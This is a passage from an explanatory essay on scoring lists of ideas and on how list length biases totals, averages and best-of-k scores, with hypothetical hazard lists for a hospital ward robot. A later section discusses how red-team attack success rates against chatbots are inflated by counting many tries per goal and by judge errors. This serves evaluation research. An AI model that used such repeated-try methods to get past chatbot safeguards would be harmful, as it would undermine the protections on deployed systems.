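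The formula needs an adjustment for luck when a score counts hits, such as unique answers. Suppose everybody has the same 30% chance that any given answer is unique, so the total depends only on length and luck. If people give 10 answers on average with a standard deviation of 5, the number of unique answers correlates .72 with length. If they answer four times as many questions and give 40 answers on average with a standard deviation of 20, the correlation rises to .90, because luck averages out over more answers. This may help explain why *Verbal fluency and creativity* (Silvia, Beaty and Nusbaum, 2013) describes the correlation between length and uniqueness scores as usually above .60, while the best-known datasets give nearly .90.

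### Dividing by length

Dividing the total score by the number of answers is the simplest correction, and it removes the correlation with length if quality and length are independent. In Pellegrino and colleagues' data, average scores correlated −.02 with the number of answers, which is indistinguishable from zero.

But an average falls whenever someone adds an item rated below it, even if the item is useful. The short list for the ward robot had five hazards with an average rating of 7.0. If its author adds a sixth hazard rated 6, the average drops to 6.8, although the hospital now knows about one more serious hazard. In the cardboard-box example, the person could raise the average from 2.9 to 3.1 by leaving out hide-and-seek.

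Pellegrino and colleagues point out that this makes the score depend on strategy. Some people write down everything that comes to mind, while others report only their best ideas. Two people who think of the same uses can get different averages because one edits more. Two models with equal knowledge of hospital robots could also get different averages if one's system prompt asked for thorough answers and the other's asked for short ones.

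Short lists also have noisier averages. Forthmann, Karwowski and Beaty note in *Don't Throw the "Bad" Ideas Away!* that an average score becomes more reliable (more consistent across repeated measurements) as the number of answers rises. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the average of five items has a standard error of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for fifty items. If many equally good generators were ranked by average score, those with short lists would tend to take both the top and the bottom places. Length can therefore strongly affect rankings even when it is uncorrelated with the average score.

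### Subtracting what length predicts

A more elaborate correction uses regression residuals. The evaluator fits a line that predicts a list's total from its number of items, then scores the list by its residual, which is how far its actual total lies above or below the line. Suppose hazard lists typically earn 3 points per item. The short list for the ward robot would be predicted to earn 15 points but earned 35, so its residual is +20. The long list would be predicted to earn 150 but earned 136, so its residual is −14.

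By construction, residuals have no linear correlation with length in the group used to fit the line. But a list's residual still depends on its length, because it equals the number of items times the gap between their average and the typical 3 points. If the short list had ten items and kept its average of 7, its residual would double to +40. Longer lists therefore spread further from the line in both directions, and a better-than-average generator would still gain by writing more.

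The line also depends on which other generators are in the comparison. If the evaluator adds several that write long, strong lists, the expected points per item rise and every other list's residual falls, even though those lists haven't changed. Adding other lists doesn't change a list's average.

A residual may also measure little when length already explains most of the total. In the 2008 debate, the creativity researcher Mark Runco argued that the part of originality that fluency does not explain is reliable. Silvia and colleagues replied that when originality and fluency correlate near .90, too little of that part remains for any statistical control to work. They accepted that many studies had found effects independent of fluency, but described those effects as small to medium and wanted a meta-analysis to settle the matter.

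A rough calculation suggests that both were partly right. Suppose a total score has a reliability of .90, which is high, and correlates .88 with list length, which the evaluator counts without error. Removing the part of the score that length predicts leaves 23% of the variance, and 10 of those 23 percentage points are measurement error. The reliability of the residual is then about .56. That is enough to detect a difference between large groups, as Runco's position requires, but it is a poor basis for deciding which of two models wrote the better hazard analysis.

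### Counting only rare answers

Runco also defended rarity thresholds, which give a point to any answer that fewer than a set percentage of people gave, such as 5% or 10%. They address a separate flaw in uniqueness scoring, which is that scores depend on the size of the sample. Among 20 people, most answers are unique. If 200 more take the test, many of those answers turn up again and lose their point, so people seem less creative. A fixed percentage does not become stricter in this way as the sample grows.

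However, thresholds do little to correct for length. Silvia and colleagues observe that the more answers a person gives, the more likely it is that at least one passes the cut-off. If each answer has a 10% chance of being rare enough, a person with five answers has a 41% chance of scoring at least one point, and a person with twenty has an 88% chance. Giving more points to rarer answers doesn't solve this either. *Scoring Originality in Mathematical Problem-Solving* (2026) gives the example of two students who produce only rare solutions but get different totals because one wrote more.

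Thresholds also need large samples. Reiter-Palmon and colleagues calculate that when 2% of a sample gave an answer, the sample must include about 200 people before a scorer can be confident that the true share is below 5%. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires 259 people. Comparisons of language models are much smaller. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on car hazards. A hazard named by only one of them has a frequency of 11%, so no hazard could score under a 5% threshold.

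Rewarding rarity is also a problem in safety work because a rare answer may be clever or wrong. For example, morphine theft from a robot that carries no morphine might well appear on only one hazard list in a sample, and uniqueness scoring would give it a point unless someone first checked that it was valid. A battery fire, which every competent list should include, would earn nothing.

### One rating for the whole list

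An evaluator can also use snapshot scoring, in which a rater reads all of a person's answers and gives the set one overall rating, so there are no separate scores to combine. The method appeals partly because it takes fewer judgements. When Silvia and colleagues tested it in 2009, 226 students had given over 3,200 uses for a brick and a knife. Three raters made 9,672 judgements to rate every answer, but only 1,356 to rate each set as a whole.

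The savings came with a drawback, because personality traits predicted the snapshot scores less well than they predicted a score based on the two answers each student had picked as best. Personality explained 16% of the variance in the snapshot scores and 48% in the score from picked answers. Openness to experience, which creativity research has repeatedly linked to creative ability, predicted both, but the snapshot scores less strongly. The snapshot raters worked from the original sheets, so they could see the handwriting, the number of answers and which ones the student had circled.

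A rater who can see the length of a list may reward it, on purpose or not. In Pellegrino and colleagues' reanalysis, snapshot scores correlated .29 with fluency, compared with −.02 for averages and .88 in the Torrance norms. (Best-of-k scores had higher correlations with fluency than snapshots did, at .40 to .57, for reasons the next section explains.) Pellegrino and colleagues infer that quantity did not overly influence the raters. A correlation of .29 is compatible with that, but it could also come from raters who give some credit for length alone.

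Snapshot scores were somewhat more reliable than averages (.74 against .67), but that may be because five raters gave the snapshots and only three rated the individual answers. The averages' correlation of zero with length is good evidence that they avoid the fluency confound. It doesn't show that they measure creativity, because random numbers would also correlate at zero with length. The dataset included no outside measure of creativity, such as creative achievements, to check them against.

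Holistic rating seems likely to work less well for lists of hazards than for lists of uses for a brick. The sets in these studies had seven or eight short answers each, and even those can vary so much in quality that a single rating is hard to give. A rater with fifty failure scenarios has to weigh two grave hazards against forty trivial ones, and raters may weigh them differently. If two safety engineers give the same list a 3 and a 5, the ratings don't show how each engineer weighed the hazards or which ones they disagreed about.

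### Artefact or real tendency?

Some researchers think longer lists score higher partly because they contain more good ideas, whereas all these remedies assume that the link between length and score is a fault. Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming, held that quantity breeds quality. After studying the careers of outstanding creators, the psychologist Dean Simonton later gave the idea a more exact form, the equal-odds rule, under which the number of successful ideas is proportional to the number produced. Someone with twenty ideas will on average have twice as many good ones as someone with ten, but the average quality of their ideas will be the same.

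If the rule holds, a high total or a high count of good answers reflects something real about a productive person. Torrance and others defended the correlation between originality and fluency in his tests on similar grounds, arguing that creative people can generate many responses. Silvia and colleagues called this defense an "admission of psychometric defeat". Even if creative people do have more ideas, scores that correlate at .88 can't show that a test measures originality and fluency separately.

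In the 2008 debate, Kyung Hee Kim defended the Torrance tests by arguing that they already overcame many of these weaknesses. She pointed out that some of the figural tests, which use drawings, control for the number of responses. The reply cited two earlier studies that found a correlation of only .36 between the figural and verbal tests. If they measure largely different abilities, a sound figural test cannot make up for a flawed verbal one. This seems right, but fixing the number of responses is still a good idea. It removes the variation in length that the formula above depends on, so it might have helped the verbal tests too.

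We cannot tell from the size of the correlation whether it is an artefact. Forthmann, Szardenings and Dumas (2020), in *On the Conceptual Overlap between the Fluency Contamination Effect in Divergent Thinking*, derived the equal-odds relationship from a formal model of the fluency confound. Both describe quality per idea as independent of quantity, so the number of good ideas grows in line with the number of ideas. Some researchers interpret that pattern as contamination of a quality score, while others interpret it as how creative work happens.

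Testing whether average quality changes with length is more informative. The −.02 in Pellegrino and colleagues' data is what the equal-odds rule predicts. Jung, Wertz and colleagues (2015), in *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, tested the rule on 246 people and also found support for it. But Friis-Olivarius and Christensen found a correlation of .32 between the number of ideas and their average rating, so students who had more ideas also tended to have somewhat better ones. The relationship was roughly flat among students low in openness to experience and clearly positive among those high in it. This difference between students is real but small, and including it raised the variance that the study's model explained from 27% to 29%.

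Some evidence also suggests that quantity and quality depend on a shared ability. In a 2013 study, Silvia and colleagues gave 131 adults sixteen tasks that required quick retrieval from memory, such as listing occupations or words that begin with F. General retrieval ability predicted both how many uses people found for a rope and a box and how creative raters judged those uses to be. Since the raters gave snapshot scores, with one rating for each whole list, they may have rated some lists as more creative partly because they were longer. Even so, people who can search their memory well plausibly come up with more ideas and better ones.

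Removing everything associated with length from the score would then remove part of the ability along with the artefact. An employer who wants to know how many usable ideas a person will produce in an afternoon has good reason to count length, but a psychologist who wants to know how original the person's thinking is doesn't.

John Baer questioned the premise, shared by both sides, that there is a general creative ability for a scoring rule to measure. In *Divergent Thinking Tests Have Problems, But This Is Not the Solution*, he argued that such an ability may not exist, since people who are creative in one field are often not creative in another. He also objected to the novice raters that Silvia's group had used, because he saw no proof that their judgements matched those of experts. The first objection matters less for hazard lists, where the aim is to analyse a particular machine well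 rather than to measure general talent. The second matters more, because a student can reasonably judge uses for a brick, but judging whether a robot's lock can jam open requires knowledge of the lock.

### What carries over from people to models?

The same arithmetic applies to AI-generated lists, because it doesn't depend on who wrote them. Any total of non-negative ratings grows with length, and the correlation depends only on how much length and quality vary. Length probably varies far more among models than among people. A limit of two and a half minutes restricts how much a person can write by hand, whereas Chen and Fleming's lists grew more than 25-fold when they changed the method. A comparison of methods that differ this much falls in the bottom row of the table above, or beyond it. If every generator has to write exactly fifty items, CVₙ is zero and length cannot affect the ranking.

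The defence of the total score applies poorly to AI models. It assumes that fluency is a trait of the person, so that having many ideas is itself a sign of talent. The length of a model's list depends largely on settings, such as the limit of five scenarios per task in La Malfa and colleagues' study.

Instructions affect people as well. Silvia and colleagues told their participants that creative ideas mattered more than a large number of ideas, and they argue that without such an instruction the task becomes a test of verbal fluency. A hazard evaluation could similarly give every generator the same prompt, stating whether completeness or selectivity counts. Otherwise, two models' lists may differ in length because the models interpreted a vague request differently.

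Correlations like those in the psychological studies are also hard to obtain for models. Pellegrino and colleagues studied 201 people, whereas Lee and colleagues compared four models on HAZOP worksheets. With four data points, a correlation has to exceed .95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. An evaluator could have each model analyse many systems, but this would not increase the number of independent generators.

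The effect of list length is easier to isolate in models than in people. Psychologists mostly compare people who happen to write more with people who happen to write less, and those people differ in other ways too. An evaluator can ask the same model for ten hazards and then for forty, repeat this on several systems, and compare the average ratings. If the average stays level, the equal-odds rule holds for that model over that range, and the longer list contains about four times as many good items. People's later answers are usually more creative than their first few, but the pattern may well differ for hazards, since a model could name the most serious ones first and then have few left.

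Suppose a list of ten hazards has an average score of 6, and a list of forty that begins with the same ten has an average of 3. The longer list looks much better by total score, which doubles from 60 to 120, although its thirty extra hazards average only 2. If we compare averages instead, it looks much worse, despite containing every hazard in the shorter list.

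## Does scoring only the best few items remove the advantage of length?

A score based only on the best few items would be the same for those two lists, as long as none of the thirty extra hazards ranks among the best. How far this removes the advantage of length depends partly on who picks the best items.

### Who does the picking?

A self-picked top-k score counts only the k items that the generator picks as its best. In their study of snapshot scoring, Silvia and colleagues had students list uses for a brick and a knife, then circle the two they thought best for each object. Raters scored every answer from an alphabetical list, without knowing how many answers a student had given or which ones the student had circled. Only the two circled answers for each object counted towards a student's score, however many the student had given. In their reply to critics, Silvia and colleagues describe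 the correlations between these top-two scores and fluency as modest and occasionally negative.

Under a best-of-k score, the evaluator takes the k highest ratings after all the items have been rated. This score remains much more strongly correlated with length. In Pellegrino and colleagues' reanalysis, the correlation with the number of answers rose from .40 for a person's single best answer to .57 for the average of the best four, which made up about half of a typical list.

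People's imperfect judgement of their own ideas probably explains part of the difference. If people circled two answers blindly, their score would be the average of a random pair, and writing more would not raise it. If they always recognised the answers raters would rate highest, their score would equal the best-of-two score and have the same link with length. Real people fall somewhere in between. When Forthmann and colleagues reanalysed data from the same 226 students, scores from the circled pairs correlated .83 with scores from the highest-rated pairs.

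Mark Runco objected in 2008 that self-picking mixes two abilities, having ideas and judging them. Forthmann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the two correlated only .13, which supports him, but they reply that creative work outside the laboratory needs both. Their reply seems stronger for hazard lists than for uses for a brick, because a safety officer with an hour to spare needs the fatal overdose at the top of the list, not at number 43. Suppose the model that wrote fifty hazards for the ward robot picks one item rated 8 and two rated 5 as its best three. Its self-picked score is 6.0, while its best-of-3 score, which uses the raters' picks, is 7.0. The one-point difference measures how far the model's selection fell short of the raters'. An evaluator who wants to measure only the model's ability to generate hazards should use the raters' picks, since the models that Wu and colleagues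 tested on car hazards judged severity poorly.

### Why judge by the best item?

Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, give the standard argument for judging a list by its best ideas. They say most organisations looking for an innovation would prefer 99 bad ideas and one outstanding idea to 100 good ones. A factory has the opposite preference, because one superb unit does not make up for 99 that are scrapped. But a film studio that reads several hundred plot summaries will develop only a few of them, and the rest do it little harm. Earlier research on brainstorming had mostly measured the number of ideas or their average quality, which don't matter to the studio.

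Their experiment compared groups that worked together throughout with groups whose members first worked alone and then met. The latter produced about three times as many ideas in the same time, and both their average and their best ideas were better. Since all three measures favoured the same groups, the experiment is not evidence that judging groups by their best ideas changes which ones come out ahead. The argument for judging them that way is based on what organisations want.

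The argument applies well to deciding whether the robot can go onto the ward on Monday, but less well to the rest of safety work. The studio loses nothing by discarding its second-best plot, whereas the hospital still has to guard against its second-worst hazard. Under best-of-3 scoring, the five-item list scores 8.0 whether or not it includes the hazards rated 6 and 5, but an engineer would want to know about both.

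Girotra and colleagues identify four things that determine how good a group's chosen idea will be: the number of ideas, their average quality, how much their quality varies, and the group's ability to recognise the best one. Because a longer list contains more ideas, a best-of-k score cannot be free of the effect of length.

### How the best item improves with length

The argument treats each idea as an independent draw from a distribution of quality. Let the distribution be normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected quality of the best of n draws is then

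E(best of n) = μ + dₙσ

where dₙ depends only on n. It is zero for a single draw and rises ever more slowly after that. The table gives its value for several lengths, along with the corresponding figure for the average of the best three.

| Items in the list | Best item, in standard deviations above the mean | Average of the best three |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.47 |
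| 50 | 2.25 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.20 |

Suppose a model's hazards have a mean rating of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The best of ten will average 7.1 and the best of a hundred 9.0, even though the model is no better at thinking of hazards. This advantage is far smaller than under total scoring, where the longer list would score ten times as high. But a difference of about two points on a ten-point scale could easily decide a comparison between two models.

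Averaging several of the top items instead of scoring only the best one doesn't reduce the advantage of length. Going from ten items to a hundred raises the best item's score by just under one standard deviation, but it raises the average of the best three by slightly more than one, because the second and third items in a short list fall further below the best. This fits the rise from .40 to .57 in Pellegrino and colleagues' data. They take the rise to mean that people need many ideas to have several very good ones, which describes the same effect.

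The formula also implies that the winner can depend on list length, even when both models write the same number of items. Suppose one model's hazard scores average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 4 with a standard deviation of 2. If each writes three items, the first model's best item has the higher expected score, at 5.8 against 5.7. If each writes ten, the second model leads by 7.1 to 6.5. Anyone who reports that one model "finds worse failures" than another should therefore say how many items each wrote.

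Two features of real lists weaken the effect. First, rating scales have a maximum. If one item in ten earns the maximum rating, a list of ten has a 65% chance of containing such an item and a list of fifty has a 99% chance. Once a list contains one, extra length cannot raise the rating of its best item, but when most lists contain one, the score can no longer separate good generators from very good ones. Second, the items in a model's list are not independent draws. If the model lists the gravest hazards first, items 11 to 100 will rarely displace them from the best few.

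### Lucky ratings

The analysis so far assumes perfect ratings. Real raters make errors, so choosing the highest-rated items favors overrated items as well as good ones.

The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the ratings, which is the share of their variance that reflects true differences between items. Let the true quality of items have a standard deviation of 1 and let reliability be 0.5. The errors then also have a standard deviation of 1, and the observed ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 observed ratings will lie on average 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 above the mean. Only half of that distance is real, because half of the variance is real, so the item is truly 1.77 above the mean. In general, for reliability r and a true standard deviation σ,

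apparent advantage of the best item = dₙσ / √r

true advantage of the best item = dₙσ√r

For a list of ten, the same ratings would make the best item look 2.18 above the mean when it is truly 1.09 above. Rating error therefore inflates the short list's score by 1.09 and the long list's by 1.77.

In an extreme case, a list might contain one mediocre hazard in a hundred different wordings, which raters see separately. The entries would all have the same quality, but with errors of the same size, the luckiest would appear 2.5 points better than it is. A generator could therefore raise its score without any new ideas, unless somebody merged the repeats first.

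A reliability of 0.5 is not unusually low. Forthmann and colleagues report agreement of 0.43 among the three raters of the brick and knife answers, even after averaging their ratings. Agreement was much higher in Pellegrino and colleagues' data, at 0.84 to 0.91 depending on the object. The reliability of hazard ratings could fall anywhere in this range, so an evaluator who uses a best-of-k score needs to measure it.

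More raters reduce the problem. If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four equally good, independent raters has a reliability of 0.8, and the best of 100 items then appears to be 2.80 above the mean when it is really 2.24 above. Girotra and colleagues collected about twenty ratings for each idea and also asked about forty consumers whether they would buy the resulting product. Few safety teams could collect that many ratings for a list of fifty hazards. A method that needs fewer ratings is to have one set of raters choose the finalists and a second set, who don't know the first ratings, score them again. The second ratings contain new errors, but these are as likely to lower a score as to raise it, so on average the second ratings give the true 1.77. Running the same LLM judge twice would not work as well, because a model that overrates an item once will probably overrate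 it again for the same reason.

Self-picked scores avoid this inflation because the generator chooses items before anyone has rated them. This is a better reason to use self-picked scores than people's inability to spot their best ideas.

### Comparing equal samples

If one list has ten items and another has a hundred, an evaluator can compare how good the best item would be, on average, in a random sample of ten from each. An exact formula gives this average over all possible samples, so the evaluator doesn't need to rely on a single sample, which would waste most of the longer list's ratings and leave the result to chance.

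A list with three items rated 3, 5 and 9 shows how it works for samples of two. There are three possible pairs. The best item is 5 in one of them and 9 in the other two, so the expected best of two is (5 + 9 + 9) / 3, or 7.7. For a list of n items and samples of size m, put the ratings in order from lowest to highest and call them x₁ to xₙ. Item i is the best in a sample only if the other m − 1 items all come from the i − 1 items below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the expected best is

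E(best of m) = Σ xᵢ × C(i − 1, m − 1) / C(n, m), summed from i = m to n

The same approach works when ratings are tied, and it also works for the average of the best three items in each sample. A computer can approximate the result by drawing a few thousand random samples.

With samples of five, the five-item list for the ward robot scores 9.0, since its only possible sample is the whole list. The fifty-item list scores 4.6, because a random sample of five from it has a 19% chance of including at least one of the two hazards rated 8, and a 31% chance of containing nothing rated above 2.

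This is a fair comparison of what each generator produces per item, but, as with the average, adding weak items lowers a list's score. The long list would have scored 7.3 if it had stopped after its ten best items. The forty weak items lower its score to 4.6, although they take nothing away from the list. The choice of m controls how much this matters. The formula gives the ordinary average at m = 1 and the highest rating in the list at m = n, so any value in between is a compromise between the two. Equal samples also equalise the inflation from rating errors, provided that raters are equally reliable on both lists and the items vary to the same extent.

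Random sampling makes most sense when the items are repeated tries at the same thing, in no particular order, which is usually not true of a model's hazard list. If the model puts its most serious hazards first, five random items from a list of fifty will understate how well it would have done if asked for only five. For such lists, it is safer for the prompt to require exactly the same number of items from every generator.

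Repeated tries are common in the evaluation of programs that write code, where the measure known as pass@k is the yes-or-no version of the same formula. (The k in its name is the number of tries, which is m in the formula above.) A model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. The chance that a random set of k attempts includes at least one success is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

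If 3 of 20 attempts succeed, the exact formula for pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, gives 60%. A shortcut uses the 15% success rate to calculate 1 − 0.85⁵, which gives 56%. The shortcut is too low on average because the chance of at least one success rises steeply at first and then flattens, so underestimating the success rate lowers the result more than an equal overestimate raises it. The exact formula is unbiased for independent attempts, and it uses all twenty of them, whereas a single run of five would give only a yes or a no.

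### How many items should count?

A score based on fewer items contains less information, and one item can easily get an odd rating. Psychologists measure a score's reliability by checking how consistently it ranks people across several objects. Forthmann and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Mathias Benedek and others that used six idea-generation tasks. The average of all answers had a reliability of .87, while the single best answer had a reliability below .60. Pellegrino and colleagues' figures show how reliability changes as more answers count, when the answers are picked by the raters' scores.

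| Score | Reliability | Correlation with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | .56 | .40 |
| Best two | .65 | .48 |
| Best three | .70 | .54 |
| Best four | .72 | .57 |
| Best five | .73 | .55 |
| Average of all answers | .67 | −.02 |

Most of the gain comes by the third answer. In *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments*, Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues (2025) similarly found, with 300 people recruited online, that decent reliability required at least three answers. They also compared the scores with people's everyday creative activities, beliefs about their own creativity and openness to experience. Snapshot scores and best-of-3 scores agreed best with these measures. This agreement matters more than the reliability result, because a score can be consistent without measuring the right thing.

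In Pellegrino and colleagues' table, the best three answers gave a slightly more reliable score than the average of all answers, even though the best-three score uses less information. Length is a likely reason, because people who give many answers for a paperclip also tend to give many for a rope. The number of answers was more consistent across objects (.85) than any of the quality scores, and a best-of-3 score that correlates .54 with length will pick up some of that consistency. An evaluator who chose k by reliability alone might therefore choose the score that measures length best.

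The figure of three also comes from people who wrote about eight answers each. It may be a poor guide to lists of fifty hazards, where three items are a much smaller share of the whole. If the purpose is to find the worst failure, k should stay small whatever the reliability, and the evaluator can make the score more reliable by testing each generator on more systems. The Spearman–Brown formula is a standard way to predict how reliability grows with the length of a test. Applied to Pellegrino and colleagues' figures, which come from three objects, it suggests that a test would need about ten objects to reach a reliability of .80 if only the best answer counted, and about six if the best three did. Recruiting people for ten tasks is laborious, but a model can analyse ten hospital robots in an afternoon, which leaves rating the results as the main work.

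Forthmann and colleagues propose to steady the score by using the remaining items. Their model puts each person's answers in order from best to worst and numbers them 0, 1, 2 and so on. It then fits a line through the ratings:

rating = person's top score + adjustment for the object + slope × rank

The height of the line at rank 0 estimates the quality of the person's best answer. The slope shows how quickly that person's answers get worse, and it can vary by person and by object. If the first two answers are both given rank 0, the height estimates the quality of the best two instead. Weaker answers help locate the line, but they don't lower the score the way they lower an average.

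For the students with the brick and the knife, reliability rose sharply, from .40 to .93 for the single best answer and from .47 to .92 for the two circled answers, compared with .72 for the average. In a second dataset, 149 students had thirty seconds for each of thirteen objects, and software scored their answers by how far their meaning was from the object. The reliability of the single best answer rose from .77 to .88, although people gave only two or three answers per object.

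The scores may not have become that much more accurate. When a score becomes more reliable, its correlations with other measures should rise by a factor equal to the square root of the ratio of the new reliability to the old. Forthmann and colleagues correlated the brick and knife scores with tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and strategy, and with openness. For the single best answer, these four correlations should have risen by a factor of about 1.5, but their average rose only from .16 to .18 after the change. For the two circled answers, the average rose from .13 to .20, about as much as expected. Forthmann and colleagues describe the gains as modest and say that they would not reach statistical significance. Sorting may partly explain the discrepancy. Ratings arranged from highest to lowest look orderly even if they are random, so the model could overestimate their precision.

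A straight line also describes many hazard lists poorly. A line fitted to the ward robot's fifty items in rank order starts at about 4.5, far below the two hazards rated 8. The model would work better for lists whose quality declines steadily. For a list with a few grave hazards and many trivial ones, rating the top items a second time seems a better use of effort.

### Can language models do the rating?

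*Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* tested five language models as raters, using answers that 300 people gave to five alternate uses tasks. Two of the models, CLAUS and OCSAI, were specialised for scoring creativity, and three were general-purpose (GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5). Most earlier studies only compared models' ratings with human ratings, which treats the human ratings as correct. This study compared both kinds of rating with outside criteria, so it could show whether a model did better than the human raters. The general-purpose models did as well as the human raters or slightly better, especially with best-of-3 scores.

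This is encouraging for anyone who wants a best-of-3 score for thousands of lists, and the models have improved a great deal since. But the result comes from people's answers about uses for household objects, which a rater can judge with little technical knowledge. When a model rates lists written by other models, its mistakes may be systematic. For example, a judge that overrates dramatic wording will overrate every dramatic item, and a best-of-3 score will then be based on those items, whereas an average would dilute the mistake. Before relying on such a score, an evaluator should have engineers check the top three items from a sample of lists, because agreement on the list as a whole is weak evidence of agreement at the top.

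### Success rates in red teaming

Red teams that test chatbots often report an attack success rate. This is usually the share of their goals that they achieved, not the share of their attempts that succeeded, and a team may make many attempts at each goal. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates are meaningless because success was counted differently for the two rates.

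In one of their examples, researchers reported a success rate of .89 for their own method and .31 for an established one. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, and in effect it counted the goal as achieved if any of them succeeded. The established method had one. If a single response has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 is

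1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² = 0.98

So a method that almost never works on a given try can have a nearly perfect success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for the new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. A larger trial or a significance test would not make the comparison valid, because the two numbers estimate different things.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition achieves by itself. An earlier study had sent 160 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model, once each, and reported a success rate of 31%. When they sent the same requests 50 times each, with settings that made the responses vary more, at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods in the earlier study had reached 88% with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not strictly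 comparable, but most of the best method's apparent advantage could come from the number of tries.

The formula above can't convert an average single-try rate into a best-of-many rate, because the best-of-many rate also depends on how failures are spread across requests. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 20% of single tries. One always fails on a fifth of requests and never on the others, so its rate with 49 tries per request is still 20%. The other has a 20% chance of failing on each try at every request, so its rate with 49 tries is practically 100%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their own experiment. As they made a model's responses more random, its single-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range while its best-of-49 rate climbed, because more requests had a small chance of making the model fail instead of almost none. To compare two systems fairly,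 evaluators need the result of every try for every request, so that they can calculate both systems' rates for the same number of tries. Published studies often omit even the definition of a successful try.

Errors by the judge cause further trouble. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, the expected reported rate is

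TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and a judge is right 80% of the time on each. The judge makes more false alarms than misses on one system and more misses than false alarms on the other, so the reported rates are 60% and 46%. Counting the best of many tries can make false alarms a much bigger problem, for the same reason that picking the highest ratings favours items that were rated highly by luck. If a judge wrongly flags each harmless response with an independent 1% chance, a system that never fails would appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 tries at each.

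None of this applies to a red team that only wants to know whether a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues explicitly exempt such work because it produces examples, not measurements. If a tester gets the ward robot to open a box on the wrong floor at the 392nd attempt, the engineers have a fault to fix. The number of attempts matters when someone wants to claim that this robot is safer than another.

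## How should repeats and categories be counted?

A best-of-3 score of 9 means that a list for the ward robot contains three serious hazards, but all three could be collisions. The hospital also needs to know whether the list includes wrong medicines, theft and blocked exits. Psychologists measure this range with a flexibility score, which gives people one point for each different category in their answers.

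*Scoring of Divergent Thinking Tests* calculates the score for the cardboard-box example, in which eleven of the thirteen answers are acceptable. The categories come from Torrance's 1966 manual.

| Category | Answers |
|---|---|
| Growing | Flowerpot |
| Animal shelter | Shelter for guinea pigs |
| Furniture | Lampshade, chair |
| Surface transport | Sled, sailing boat |
| Household appliances | Plate, sieve |
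| Games | Basketball hoop, hide-and-seek |
| Education | Tool to measure a room |

The answers fall into seven categories, so the flexibility score is 7. The chair adds no point because the lampshade already earned the one for furniture. An answer's quality doesn't affect this score. Hide-and-seek, the lowest-rated answer, would have earned the point for games if the basketball hoop had not come first.

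Some psychologists count switches instead, giving a point whenever an answer belongs to a different category from the one before. This person scores 8, partly for returning to transport and games after leaving them. The same eleven answers would score 6 if grouped by category, and up to 10 in another order. Switch counts are therefore a poor choice for hazard lists, since a model would lose points for grouping its hazards under headings.

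### Why longer lists reach more categories

Every extra item is another chance to reach a new category. Grajzel, Acar and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring flexibility*, cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of .79 between flexibility and fluency and concluded that the fluency confound is even worse for flexibility than for originality.

If each item falls in category j with probability pⱼ, independently of the others, a list of n items is expected to reach

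E(categories) = Σ [1 − (1 − pⱼ)ⁿ]

If each item is equally likely to fall into any of the ward robot's six categories, a list of five items covers 3.6 categories on average, a list of ten covers 5.0 and a list of twenty covers 5.8. The five-item list covered three, which is close to the average for that length and so is hardly evidence of a narrow analysis. Nearly every list of fifty would cover all six, so coverage would no longer separate good generators from bad ones.

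Dividing the number of categories by the number of items overcorrects for length. The cardboard-box answers score 7/11, or 0.64. The short hazard list scores 3/5, or 0.60, and the long one scores 6/50, or 0.12. Because there are only six hazard categories, no fifty-item hazard list can score above 0.12.

### When are two hazards the same?

An evaluator can also merge the repeats and count what is left, which gives the distinct count. This requires a rule for what counts as a repeat. Suppose a model's list for the ward robot includes these five items:

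1. Someone on the third floor calls the lift, and the robot gets out there and unlocks a box meant for the fourth floor.
2. Someone on the second floor calls the lift, and the robot gets out there and unlocks the same box.
3. The robot follows an outdated map and unlocks a box where a ward used to be.
4. A pharmacist puts the wrong label on a box.
5. A pharmacist selects the wrong ward on the screen.

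All five end with medicines at the wrong ward, where a patient may get the wrong drug.

| Items are the same if they share a | Groups | Distinct count |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | 1–5 together | 1 |
| Fix | 1–2, 3, 4–5 | 3 |
| Cause | 1–2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Wording | None | 5 |

The five errors need three fixes if the robot checks the floor number before it leaves the lift, somebody keeps the map up to date, and a second person checks the label and the screen before departure. If nurses instead scan every bag at the bedside, that single fix could catch all five. The evaluator therefore has to decide which safeguards count as different before merging anything.

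Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, a test of how varied language models' answers are, use a rule close to "same fix". They treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two retellings of a story with the same plot and different character names are the same. For a safety engineer, the question becomes whether the second item would change anything she does. This seems the best default for comparing generators. Merging by consequence would hide the difference between a model that found one cause and a model that found four, while counting by wording would let a model earn a point for every floor in the hospital. (A later section discusses deliberate splitting.)

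A merged group also needs a single rating. The average is safer than the highest, since a hazard that appears in many versions has more chances to get a high rating by luck. The engineers should still receive the original items, because somebody who reads only "medicines released at the wrong ward" might fix the lift problem and overlook the labels.

### Can software recognise repeats?

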